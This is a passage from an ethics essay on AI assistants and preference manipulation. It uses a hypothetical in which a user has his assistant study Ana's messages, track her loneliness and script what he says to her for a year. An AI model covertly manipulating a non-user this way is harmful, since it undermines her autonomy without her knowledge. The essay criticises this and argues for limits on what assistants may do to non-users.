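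Applied strictly, this rule would also prevent an assistant from teaching Ana anything that improved her standards. An exception for changes a person asks for would help. The assistant could then try to help the daughter who craves a drug stop wanting it, if she asked. If only her father asked, it could help him write to her, but it shouldn't try to change her cravings without her knowledge.

Ben could make the same request as the father. His assistant could help him write Ana a letter setting out his best arguments, and she could read it, show it to friends and disagree. He might instead ask it to study her messages, learn when she feels lonely, and suggest what to say to her each evening for a year. His wish wouldn't need to be in a reward model, because the assistant would be doing what its user wanted. By Colburn's test, any desire this produced in Ana would be suspect if it could survive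 only while she didn't know about the plan. Giving every user an obedient assistant therefore doesn't protect her unless developers also limit what each assistant may do to people who aren't its users.
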